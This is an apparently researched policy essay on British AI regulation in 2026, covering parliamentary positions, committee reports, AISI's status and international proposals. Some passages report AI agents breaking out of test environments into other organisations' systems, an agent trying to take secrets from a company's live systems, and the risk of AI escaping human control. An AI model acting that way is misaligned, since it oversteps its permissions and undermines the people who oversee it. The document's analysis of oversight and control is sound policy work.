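Ministers could reasonably have objected that there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a ban might be impossible to apply, and that a ban in Britain alone would hardly affect companies that train their models in America or China. The second objection does not apply to an international agreement, which was the aim of both appeals. Viscount Camrose, the former Conservative AI minister, told the Lords in January that any regulation of superintelligence would have to be global. Lloyd agreed that working with other countries was important, and cited Britain's role in coordinating the network of national testing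 institutes.

In June the Labour peer Lord Brooke raised the main difficulty with Lloyd, which was that any agreement would depend on China and the United States. He thought the United States would rather lead the world in AI than regulate it internationally. Lloyd answered his other question, about British sovereignty in AI, but did not say whether she agreed. Ministers neither accepted red lines nor argued against them, so it is hard to tell whether they thought red lines were wrong in principle or just unachievable.

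## Where the other parties and Parliament stand

The Conservatives built the evaluation-first approach and were still defending it two years after losing office. On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on whether Britain needed an AI law covering every sector. Lord Markham spoke last before the minister, in the place the Lords normally gives to the official opposition, and took a position close to the government's (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

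Markham accepted that Britain "definitely" needed some controls on AI, for example on chatbots that encourage suicide, models that pass on dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, and nudification. But he called AI "a winner-takes-all world", and recalled how a small, technologically advanced Spanish army had beaten a much larger Aztec one. He preferred Britain to lead in AI development rather than restrict itself, unless every country and every terrorist group accepted the same rules. He credited his party with founding AISI and with letting existing regulators apply the AI principles, which at first had no legal force. He thought no single AI regulator could cover fields as different as health and defence.

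This is a reasonable argument against restricting what British companies may build, but a weaker one against compulsory testing, which by itself leaves developers free to build and sell. Markham's examples also pose a problem for his argument, because it is hard to see which sector regulator would stop a general chatbot from explaining how to make a biological weapon. He did not repeat his party's February 2024 statement that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. He had only a few minutes to speak, so the omission does not prove that the party had changed its mind.

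Baroness Lloyd, the technology minister, said she "heartily" agreed with the peers who had praised AISI, including Markham. But Markham had also complained that he did not know whether the government would keep the existing framework or replace it. Another speaker had made a similar complaint in Parliament on 8 January, saying that companies were preparing for possibly heavy-handed rules while ministers left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). This uncertainty could be objectionable both to people who wanted the frontier bill and to those who feared it.

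### Conservatives outside the front bench

Five other Conservatives spoke on 4 June, and they disagreed with one another. Lord Young of Acton was the most hostile to regulation. He argued that Anthropic had let AISI evaluate Claude Mythos Preview because companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. He thought new rules would favour large firms that could afford compliance departments. He wanted trade agreements, starting with one with the United States, to include an international framework based on the American constitution's protection of free speech.

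Young's first argument became weaker three months later, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. Whatever incentive the company had in April did not guarantee access in September. His worry about small firms is a fair objection to a law covering everyone who uses AI, but it hardly applies to Labour's narrow bill.

Lord Harper, who had served in the previous government, wanted a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of AI principles. He opposed a single regulator and called AISI "the thing that we are doing well". His Act would complete the Conservatives' 2023 scheme but place no duty on the companies building frontier models.

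Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, said legislation was long overdue. The day before, Google had announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work, after the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. Black took this as proof that large technology companies would not leave Britain because of proportionate rules. The case is useful evidence, but Google had an established British search business to protect. An AI laboratory might find it easier to launch a new model elsewhere first and bring it to Britain later.

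Baroness Harding, a Conservative who wants more regulation, again asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryology. She warned that doing nothing would repeat the history of social media, where years of harm had led to calls for bans, but said that "banning the technology is a really bad idea".

### The Holmes bill

Lord Holmes, the Conservative backbencher who secured the debate, had been trying to legislate on AI since 2023. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill was before Parliament in the 2024–26 session, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* records. It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member without government backing. Such bills rarely become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time, and they lapse when the session ends. By June 2026 a new session had begun, and Holmes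 used the debate to press ministers for a government bill.

His bill would strengthen obligations on transparency, labelling, auditing, and the use of copyrighted work, according to Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*. He described a broader design to the Lords:

- Parliament would give legal force to a set of principles, including transparency, inclusion, accountability and the ability of systems to work together.
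- Businesses would have "AI responsible officers".
- Labelling would help to address the dispute over developers' use of creative work.
- The public would have a say in how Britain pursued the opportunities of AI.

Holmes was mainly concerned with harms that people already suffered. He gave the example of young people who are rejected for jobs by software, do not know that AI was involved, and could do little about it if they found out. In February, his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) had made the same case for a single law covering the whole economy.

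Labour had promised to regulate a few developers because of what their most powerful models might do, while Holmes wanted common principles for the many organisations that use AI. He described no power in the bill for AISI to demand an unreleased model or for a minister to delay a launch. Parliament could pass either law without the other, and ministers would have to answer the case for each separately.

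#### The minister's reply

Lloyd repeated the government's usual answer about regulating AI at the point of use. She said ministers had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. She also cited the sandbox powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill, and said Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings.

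With seven minutes left, Harper asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its original commitment. She said that AI had many applications and that regulators understood the risks in their own sectors. That cannot explain the change, because ministers had said the same about regulators in January 2025 while still promising a frontier law. Harper had described the original commitment as a cross-sector law, but Labour's manifesto promised rules for a few frontier companies. This made the question easier for Lloyd, who could defend sector regulation without mentioning those rules.

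Holmes then asked what happened in a field that had no competent regulator, and how the government would keep its approach consistent. Lloyd answered the second question by saying that consistency was not always the most important aim, since an energy regulator might have to think about decarbonisation while another put consumers first. This is a good reason to let regulators apply a rule differently, but it does not help a person harmed in a field that nobody regulates.

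### The Liberal Democrats and the smaller parties

Of the parties represented in the debate, the Liberal Democrats were the most united in favour of a law. Lord Clement-Jones, their last speaker, called the frontier bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" and asked for a cross-sector framework. He also objected to the government's planned Regulating for Growth Bill. The notes on the bill suggested that ministers could permanently disapply existing law after a successful sandbox trial, which he feared would give them too much power.

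Lord McNally wanted a committee of both Houses to examine a draft AI bill before its introduction. He had sat on a similar committee for the Communications Act 2003. He also proposed a standing group modelled on COBRA, the government's emergency committee, to anticipate problems with AI.

Liberal Democrat MPs focused more on frontier models. Sarah Olney asked for the missing consultation, Charlie Maynard questioned AISI's lack of power over developers, and Sir Ed Davey raised Mythos 5.1 with Andy Burnham. Their questions were closer to Labour's old promise than Clement-Jones's cross-sector framework was, though a broad law could include duties on frontier developers.

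Reform UK, the Greens and the Scottish National Party (SNP) took no part in the June debate. The SNP does not take seats in the Lords. None of the three had a member on either committee that called for AI legislation that autumn, so the committees' "cross-party" agreement was among Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members and one independent peer.

This leaves the approach vulnerable to a change of government. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer who belongs to no party group, said in the June debate that a British government in three years might share President Trump's view of AI governance. He said ministers could then close AISI or change its purpose overnight, because it was only a unit within a department. He had drafted a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but it was not drawn in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority. Under his plan,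 AISI would also advise on whether an AI system designed by another AI was safe or should be banned in Britain.

### Labour's own critics

Labour members began to question the delay to the frontier AI bill early in 2025. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, had expected the bill to arrive soon. By March she was asking whether the delay was a response to JD Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation, and her committee had raised the matter with Lord Vallance, the science minister, according to Jackson (2025) in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

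Some in the party wanted to go beyond the manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), by a Labour supporter of the autumn 2025 appeal for a ban on superintelligence, proposed using the overdue bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI monitoring developers and enforcing the ban. The article presented this as fulfilling the manifesto, but Labour had promised only "binding regulation", which could mean much less.

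On 4 June 2026 two peers from Lloyd's own party, Labour, pressed her on AI regulation. Lord Watson of Invergowrie called point-of-use regulation "a weaker approach". He said Anthropic had chosen not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but a company driven more by profit might choose differently. Baroness Alexander asked for the long-promised consultation and for regulation while companies were still developing models. She also asked whether ministers would require tests before the release of high-risk systems, as she said the United States had just done.

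Alexander told peers that a new executive order compelled American companies to submit frontier models for review. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who sits outside the party groups, asked Lloyd to go further than the United States and make a British scheme mandatory, which implied that the American one was voluntary. The debate did not establish whether a mandatory British scheme would match the American one or go beyond it.

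Seventeen peers spoke before Lloyd, and only Young and Markham mainly urged restraint. The position the two front benches shared therefore had little active support in the debate. This does not mean that most of the Lords wanted a law, since peers who care about regulating AI are more likely to attend a debate on it.

### Two committees ask for a law

In the autumn of 2026 two committees of backbenchers recommended much stronger powers than Labour's narrow bill would have contained. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after an inquiry that began in July 2025 and heard evidence at ten sessions. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

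| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Labour members | 6 | 7 |
| Conservative members | 3 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat members | 2 | 2 |
| Crossbench members | 1 | None |
| Main subject | Harm to people's rights | Safety and security of frontier AI |

Labour held a majority on the business committee and half the seats on the human rights committee, so neither report was an opposition attack on the government. Ten members attended the 9 September meeting where the human rights committee agreed its report, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). A committee's agreement to a report does not show that each member supports every recommendation, so the committees' membership is better evidence of broad sympathy for a law than of support for any particular power.

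#### The human rights committee

The committee found that British law mostly applied to organisations that used AI, and let large developers pass liability on to them. Those organisations often had fewer resources than the developers and were less able to find faults. The Conservatives had identified the same problem in 2024 but set conditions for legislating, whereas the committee wanted the law changed at once.

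The human rights committee proposed a single AI bill that would place heavier duties on riskier systems. Software for shopping or planning a party would face light requirements, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to look for and act on risks in line with their role. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, watch for harms, hear concerns about AI, and have the power to punish companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Requiring prior approval for some systems amounts to licensing, which neither main party had offered in government.

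The committee's summary says that "the most dangerous uses of AI should be banned". Most of its examples are uses, including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the exact list. But the recommendation also covers the "development and provision" of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks) and superintelligence, if they "risk causing widespread and very serious harm". That includes systems able to escape effective human control.

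This is the clearest call for prohibition from any official body in the British debate, but its scope is uncertain. It might ban all artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that any such system carries the risk, or only systems found to be dangerous. The narrower ban would depend on evaluations to show that a system could evade control. Because a ban on development has to apply before a system is finished, Parliament would also need to set a limit in advance, perhaps based on a model's measured abilities or the computing power used to train it. The recommendation does not include such a limit.

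The committee's witnesses did not all agree that new law was needed. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said the problems AI posed for privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That supports the government's trust in existing regulators where one has clear legal duties, but not on frontier risks, which have no regulator of their own.

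The committee also said that Britain should seek to join international declarations on AI safety, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Britain had signed in New Delhi that February, but its refusal to sign in Paris a year earlier conflicts with this advice. Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline for answering the report had passed "with no commitments".

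#### Guardrails for growth

The business committee focused on the companies the frontier bill was meant to cover. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered them. AISI appeared on the last panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four weeks later the committee agreed its first report, which also drew on earlier hearings.

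Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they applied different safety thresholds and judged their own compliance. The committee called AISI's work invaluable, but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would hear about an incident, or that anyone would act if AISI and a company disagreed about safety. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards:

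1. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No law gives public bodies access to frontier models.
3. Developers' claims about safety receive no guaranteed independent check.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers need not produce independently examined safety evidence before releasing a high-risk system.
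6. They need not report incidents and near misses.
7. No public body has adequate power to restrict or halt unsafe development or release.
8. Models that nobody can recall after release lack sufficient safeguards.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of establishing liability and getting redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Compulsory testing alone would fill only some of these gaps. Labour's narrow bill might have closed the second, but if AISI had then found a serious danger, no one would have had the power to act on it. The fourth gap concerns the period when a model is still inside the company, before outside testers might normally see it. The break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026 had shown that a model could do damage at that stage.

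The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. SCL reports that the regulator would be able to order independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept and answer to Parliament for those decisions. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

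This division of work partly addresses Kanishka Narayan's worry that changing the system might harm cooperation with developers. If a separate body issued the orders, AISI's staff could continue to help companies fix their models. But companies might still become more guarded with AISI, knowing that a bad result could reach the regulator.

The committee acknowledged that companies outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach" develop most of the strongest models. A British order to pause training would therefore have less effect on them than an order to delay a product or suspend a service in Britain. None of these orders could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, which is why closing the eighth gap requires safeguards before release.

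MPs also wanted international rules. They asked ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, including cooperation on access to models and an assessment of options for a treaty. But they said seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Baroness Twycross had prioritised the global approach in her letter of July 2025.

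### Public opinion

The survey evidence peers cited in June also supported the committees' position. Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute findings that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. In the institute's survey with the Alan Turing Institute, a similar share, 88%, supported a power to stop dangerous AI products.

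He did not give the wording of the questions, the sample size or the dates, so the figures warrant caution. The first question seems to have been about a regulator, with no mention of drawbacks. The second mentioned competition with other countries, which worries ministers, and just under half of respondents rejected lighter rules. The remaining 52% did not necessarily want lighter rules, because some may have been neutral or unsure.

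The figures therefore suggest that a regulator with real powers would be popular, but that the public might be divided if ministers said it would reduce investment in Britain or delay new products. They are little guide to public opinion on frontier models. Someone who wants a regulator because an employer's software treated them unfairly may have no view on whether AISI should test an unreleased model in California.

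### What the parties agree on

By 2026 the two front benches had reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Markham feared that Britain would fall behind rivals that accepted no limits, while Lloyd said that sector regulators understood how people used AI. If other countries agreed to common rules, that would weaken Markham's objection but not Lloyd's.

The caution that comes with office explains Labour's position better than the Conservatives'. Labour demanded binding rules in opposition but dropped the demand in government, when it had to consider investment and relations with Washington. The Conservatives accepted in government that binding rules would eventually be necessary, yet Markham stressed the danger of restrictions when his party was in opposition and had no companies to attract or treaties to negotiate. The Conservatives' views seem to owe more to belief than to the pressures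 of government.

The agreement was mostly between front benches. Labour and Conservative backbenchers disputed it, and members of both parties sat on the committees that asked for stronger law. But the critics wanted different changes. Harper wanted duties for existing regulators, Holmes wanted principles for the whole economy, and Byrne's committee wanted a body that could halt training.

Support for a ban was narrower still. More than 70 MPs and peers backed a British ban by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The House of Commons alone has 650 members. The article loosely calls the proposal a ban on AI but goes on to discuss superintelligence, which is evidently what the campaign meant. ControlAI's larger campaign asked for binding regulation, which many people could support without wanting a ban.

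AISI had the broadest support. Harper and Markham praised it, Tarassenko wanted to protect it by law, and Byrne's committee wanted to strengthen it. Even the LabourList article, which called for outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence, proposed AISI as the enforcer. Most of these people agreed that the state should test frontier models but disagreed about whether it should also be able to compel the companies that build them.

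## What the Burnham government kept and changed

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026 without a general election, so Labour's manifesto and majority stayed the same. His priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care. The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at the time. By the end of November he was warning MPs of a "tipping point", but his policy towards frontier developers had changed less than his language.

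### AISI moves to the Cabinet Office

Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week and shared out its work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce would drive overall strategy, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over online safety and telecoms, and the business department science and innovation.

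Kanishka Narayan, who had defended voluntary access twelve days before Starmer left, stayed on as AI minister. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), Burnham promoted him to attend Cabinet, though not as a full member.

Ministers justified abolishing DSIT by saying that technology is the foundation of every industry and public service, not a separate sector. This is a reason to spread technology policy among departments, but it does not explain why AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. A better argument for that move is that the Cabinet Office is better placed than DSIT was to bring together the departments that manage weapons risks, such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and make them act on AISI's findings. Ball cites the Government Digital Service as a precedent, because its early success in modernising public services came partly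 from the Cabinet Office's power to overrule reluctant departments. Burnham, however, moved that service to DCMS rather than the Cabinet Office.

Critics thought the reorganisation had scattered AI policy. DCMS now oversees the government's AI incubator, and the business department handles AI adoption and emerging technologies. Ball found it unclear how much of this the AI minister would run day to day. AI policy moved closer to the prime minister but lost some formal rank, because the technology secretary had been a full member of the Cabinet. A consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October, while officials changed offices and managers.

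Another consultant, Rachel Coldicutt, predicted that technology policy would recede. Frontier AI instead became more prominent, although probably more because of events than because of the new structure. Burnham told the Commons in September that Narayan's seat had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, LBC reported. On 30 November he announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A committee of ministers is a sensible remedy for divided responsibilities, but creating one four months later suggests that the first arrangement had not been enough.

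No Act established AISI, so Burnham could move it within two days of taking office. He raised the institute's standing but did not give it the basis in law that would protect it from a less friendly successor.

### The measures of 12 October

Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, which put ministers under pressure to respond. Narayan announced a package on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) distinguishes what the government would do from what it would "explore" or "look at".

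| Measure | Status on 12 October | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Decided | Government |
| Test the latest models at AISI | Under way | AISI, with developers' consent |
| Prepare a response to incidents involving AI agents | Under study | Government, with AISI and the NCSC |
| Identify and report near misses | Under study | Not settled |
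| Strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks | Under study | Not settled |
| Support AI verification | Under study, with details promised within months | Not settled |
| Hold back a system whose risks its developer cannot control | Only urged | Developers |

The ministers' firmest commitment was to extend the use of frontier AI to secure the government's own computers. In two pilots, officials had used it to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Treating frontier models as part of Britain's defences gives the government another reason to want early access to them.

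The work on AI agents addresses the concern that an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. A plan would help ministers respond to an incident but would not make one less likely.

Verification means checking developers' claims about how they built, tested and assessed a system. It could become important because countries that agreed to limit the training of powerful models would need a way to know whether everyone was complying. In October ministers offered only to say more about their support for verification.

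Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Sixteen companies had already made much the same promise at Seoul in 2024, and he attached no penalty to breaking it. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the package because it placed no new obligation on developers. That was correct on the day of the announcement, but a clause that ministers tabled a week later made it less clear-cut.

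### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Starmer's government introduced this bill in November 2025 to protect essential services from cyberattacks. It amends regulations from 2018 that already cover energy, transport, water and health services, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) lists the organisations it would add:

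- medium and large data centres;
- medium and large managed service providers, which run or protect other organisations' IT systems;
- large load controllers, which manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances;
- suppliers that regulators designate as critical to an essential service.

These organisations would have to meet security standards, notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Serious breaches could lead to fines based on turnover. Ministers could direct regulators and the organisations they supervise to take specific steps against a threat to national security.

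None of this regulates companies for developing AI. A company that ran a large data centre in Britain would have to secure the building and its networks, but the bill as introduced did not cover what its models could do. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that the data centre rules also apply to foreign operators that provide the service in Britain. Narayan had stressed in July how little British policy could do about foreign developers, yet his government was proposing to regulate foreign companies because of what they supplied to Britain.

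#### From "technology-agnostic" to a clause on AI agents

In February 2026 Starmer's government refused to add AI to the bill. An MP had proposed amendments to the clause on reporting incidents, and the minister replied that singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority. He said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government was dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use, with help from AISI (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*).

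Burnham's ministers began to widen the bill in August. They proposed powers to issue binding directions to essential services about risky suppliers, up to a ban on buying a supplier's products, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The powers were aimed at companies linked to hostile states. In principle, they might also keep a foreign AI product out of a power station or hospital, but they would not stop anyone from building one.

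On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

Critics disagreed about how far the clause reached. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She based this on the rules for critical suppliers. If an energy company relied on an AI model, she wrote, both the model and its developer could come within the bill's scope.

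In *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, described a much weaker clause. It would let the government gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent had caused an incident. One of his company's agents had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but its defences stopped the attempt. Because this caused no incident, any report would be voluntary. He thought near misses were the warnings the government most needed.

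Much of the disagreement may depend on regulations that ministers have not yet written. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Even on Smith's reading, the government would reach a developer through an essential service that used its model. It would not gain the general right to examine every frontier model before release that Labour's narrow bill was expected to provide.

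Smith also warned that regulation could slow Britain's access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are only weak evidence against a frontier law. Britain had no such law, so the 7% must have other causes, such as existing data rules or companies' commercial plans. The four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how many more releases stricter regulation might delay or prevent, though the AI Act may not account for all of it.

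#### What ministers refused to add

Several peers tried to add stronger powers to the bill. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend extending the rules to new sectors. The government rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Downing Street did not mention any new powers for AISI when it summarised the bill at the start of December.

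Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of a model that runs abroad or has already been downloaded, but less true of a service sold to British customers. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw such a service in June, although it has far more authority over the company than Britain does.

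The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of Commons select committee chairs. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said the attackers had probably used AI tools. The bill would already place binding security duties on private data centres. Burnham promised another amendment, committing the government to review whether its own services should follow the new rules.

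### Still no frontier bill

Labour's promised law for frontier developers had not appeared by the start of December. Narayan had said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", a phrase ministers under Starmer had also used. Downing Street's account of the 30 November hearing mentions the cyber bill, new money and a forthcoming cyber plan, but no bill on frontier models.

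Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September. The bill, drafted by ControlAI, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems able to cause serious damage to British security by circumventing or displacing the human authorities responsible. The definition does not depend on how a system works or how much computing power its developer used. Applying it would therefore require someone to predict or measure whether a system could circumvent or displace those authorities, preferably before it is built.

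The bill had no government support. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Ministers had also made no commitment to the laws that two parliamentary committees wanted. The government missed its mid-November deadline for replying to the human rights committee, according to Privacy International. By convention it has two months to reply to a committee's report, so its reply to the business committee, which reported on 18 November, is not due until January 2027. On 30 November Burnham outlined some of the G20 aims the business committee had asked for, but did not provide the assessment of treaty options it had also requested.

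Some of the pressure for legislation now came from developers. In a November essay Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI laws that included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This makes it harder to argue that any compulsory testing would drive companies away, though a company can support testing rules in general and still object to a separate British regime.

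### The United Nations proposal and the Manchester Compact

At the United Nations in September, Burnham proposed global principles and standards for AI, which could have been either voluntary or binding. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" to help countries reach agreement, but the offer did not address what they should forbid. President Trump rejected the idea and posted that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

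Some in Labour wanted more than principles. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He said he did not want a ban on innovation, and his proposal stopped short of the prohibition campaigners wanted.

Burnham gave his idea a name and a date on 30 November. He wants the G20, under Britain's presidency, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would rest on four guardrails:

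1. People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail comes close to a red line. Burnham said nations should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. A real red line would also specify what a developer may not do, such as training a system that can evade its operators, and how anyone would detect a breach. The announcement contains no capability threshold, ban or penalty. Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. As described so far, the compact would be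 another set of voluntary commitments, though governments could write its second and third guardrails into law.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because governments could use agreed standards to judge test results, as they might have used the abandoned Seoul thresholds. But AISI can only propose standards, and governments would have to decide whether a model that failed them could still go on sale.

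Burnham acknowledged that the world needed to move faster than November 2027, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about sixfold in the year before the summit.

### AISI's warning about its own tests

Burnham's warning drew on a letter from AISI, which he asked the institute to publish. AISI staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human direction.

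Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of a broadcaster's report, says AISI also told Burnham in the letter that current safety tests for frontier models already had significant limits. AISI said there was no reliable evidence that the tests would suit much more capable systems, and that no known method could fully ensure that models behaved as their developers intended.

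The evaluation-first approach relies on learning about models before regulating them. If tests become less informative as models improve, ministers may not learn what they are waiting to find out. The same doubts apply to a law requiring developers to pass a test before release, since a dangerous model could pass an inadequate test. They are a stronger argument for powers to delay a model when its safety is uncertain, or for limits during training.

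Burnham responded mainly by investing. The autumn Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Downing Street did not say how much of this AISI would receive. Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupted the first.

Ahead of the hearing, however, Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI developed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Earlier ministers had avoided conceding this. Burnham did not say what would replace the approach or what would lead him to decide that it had failed.

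### Continuity and change by December 2026

The five parts of the approach that Labour inherited in 2024 fared differently under Burnham.

| Part | What he kept | What he changed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Developers still decide whether AISI sees a model | AISI moved to the Cabinet Office |
| No licences or bans | Companies need no permission to train or release a model | Nothing in law |
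| Regulation at the point of use | Sector regulators, with no single AI regulator | A proposed clause on incidents involving AI agents |
| Shared science before treaties | AISI's evidence and technical standards | A push for political agreement through the G20 |
| Partnership with Washington | Reliance on American models | Open disagreement about global rules |

Most of these changes concern how the government is organised and what it says abroad, and a later prime minister could reverse them without asking Parliament. Once the clause on AI agents becomes law, however, removing it would take another Act, though how much developers must do to comply will depend on regulations that ministers have not yet written.
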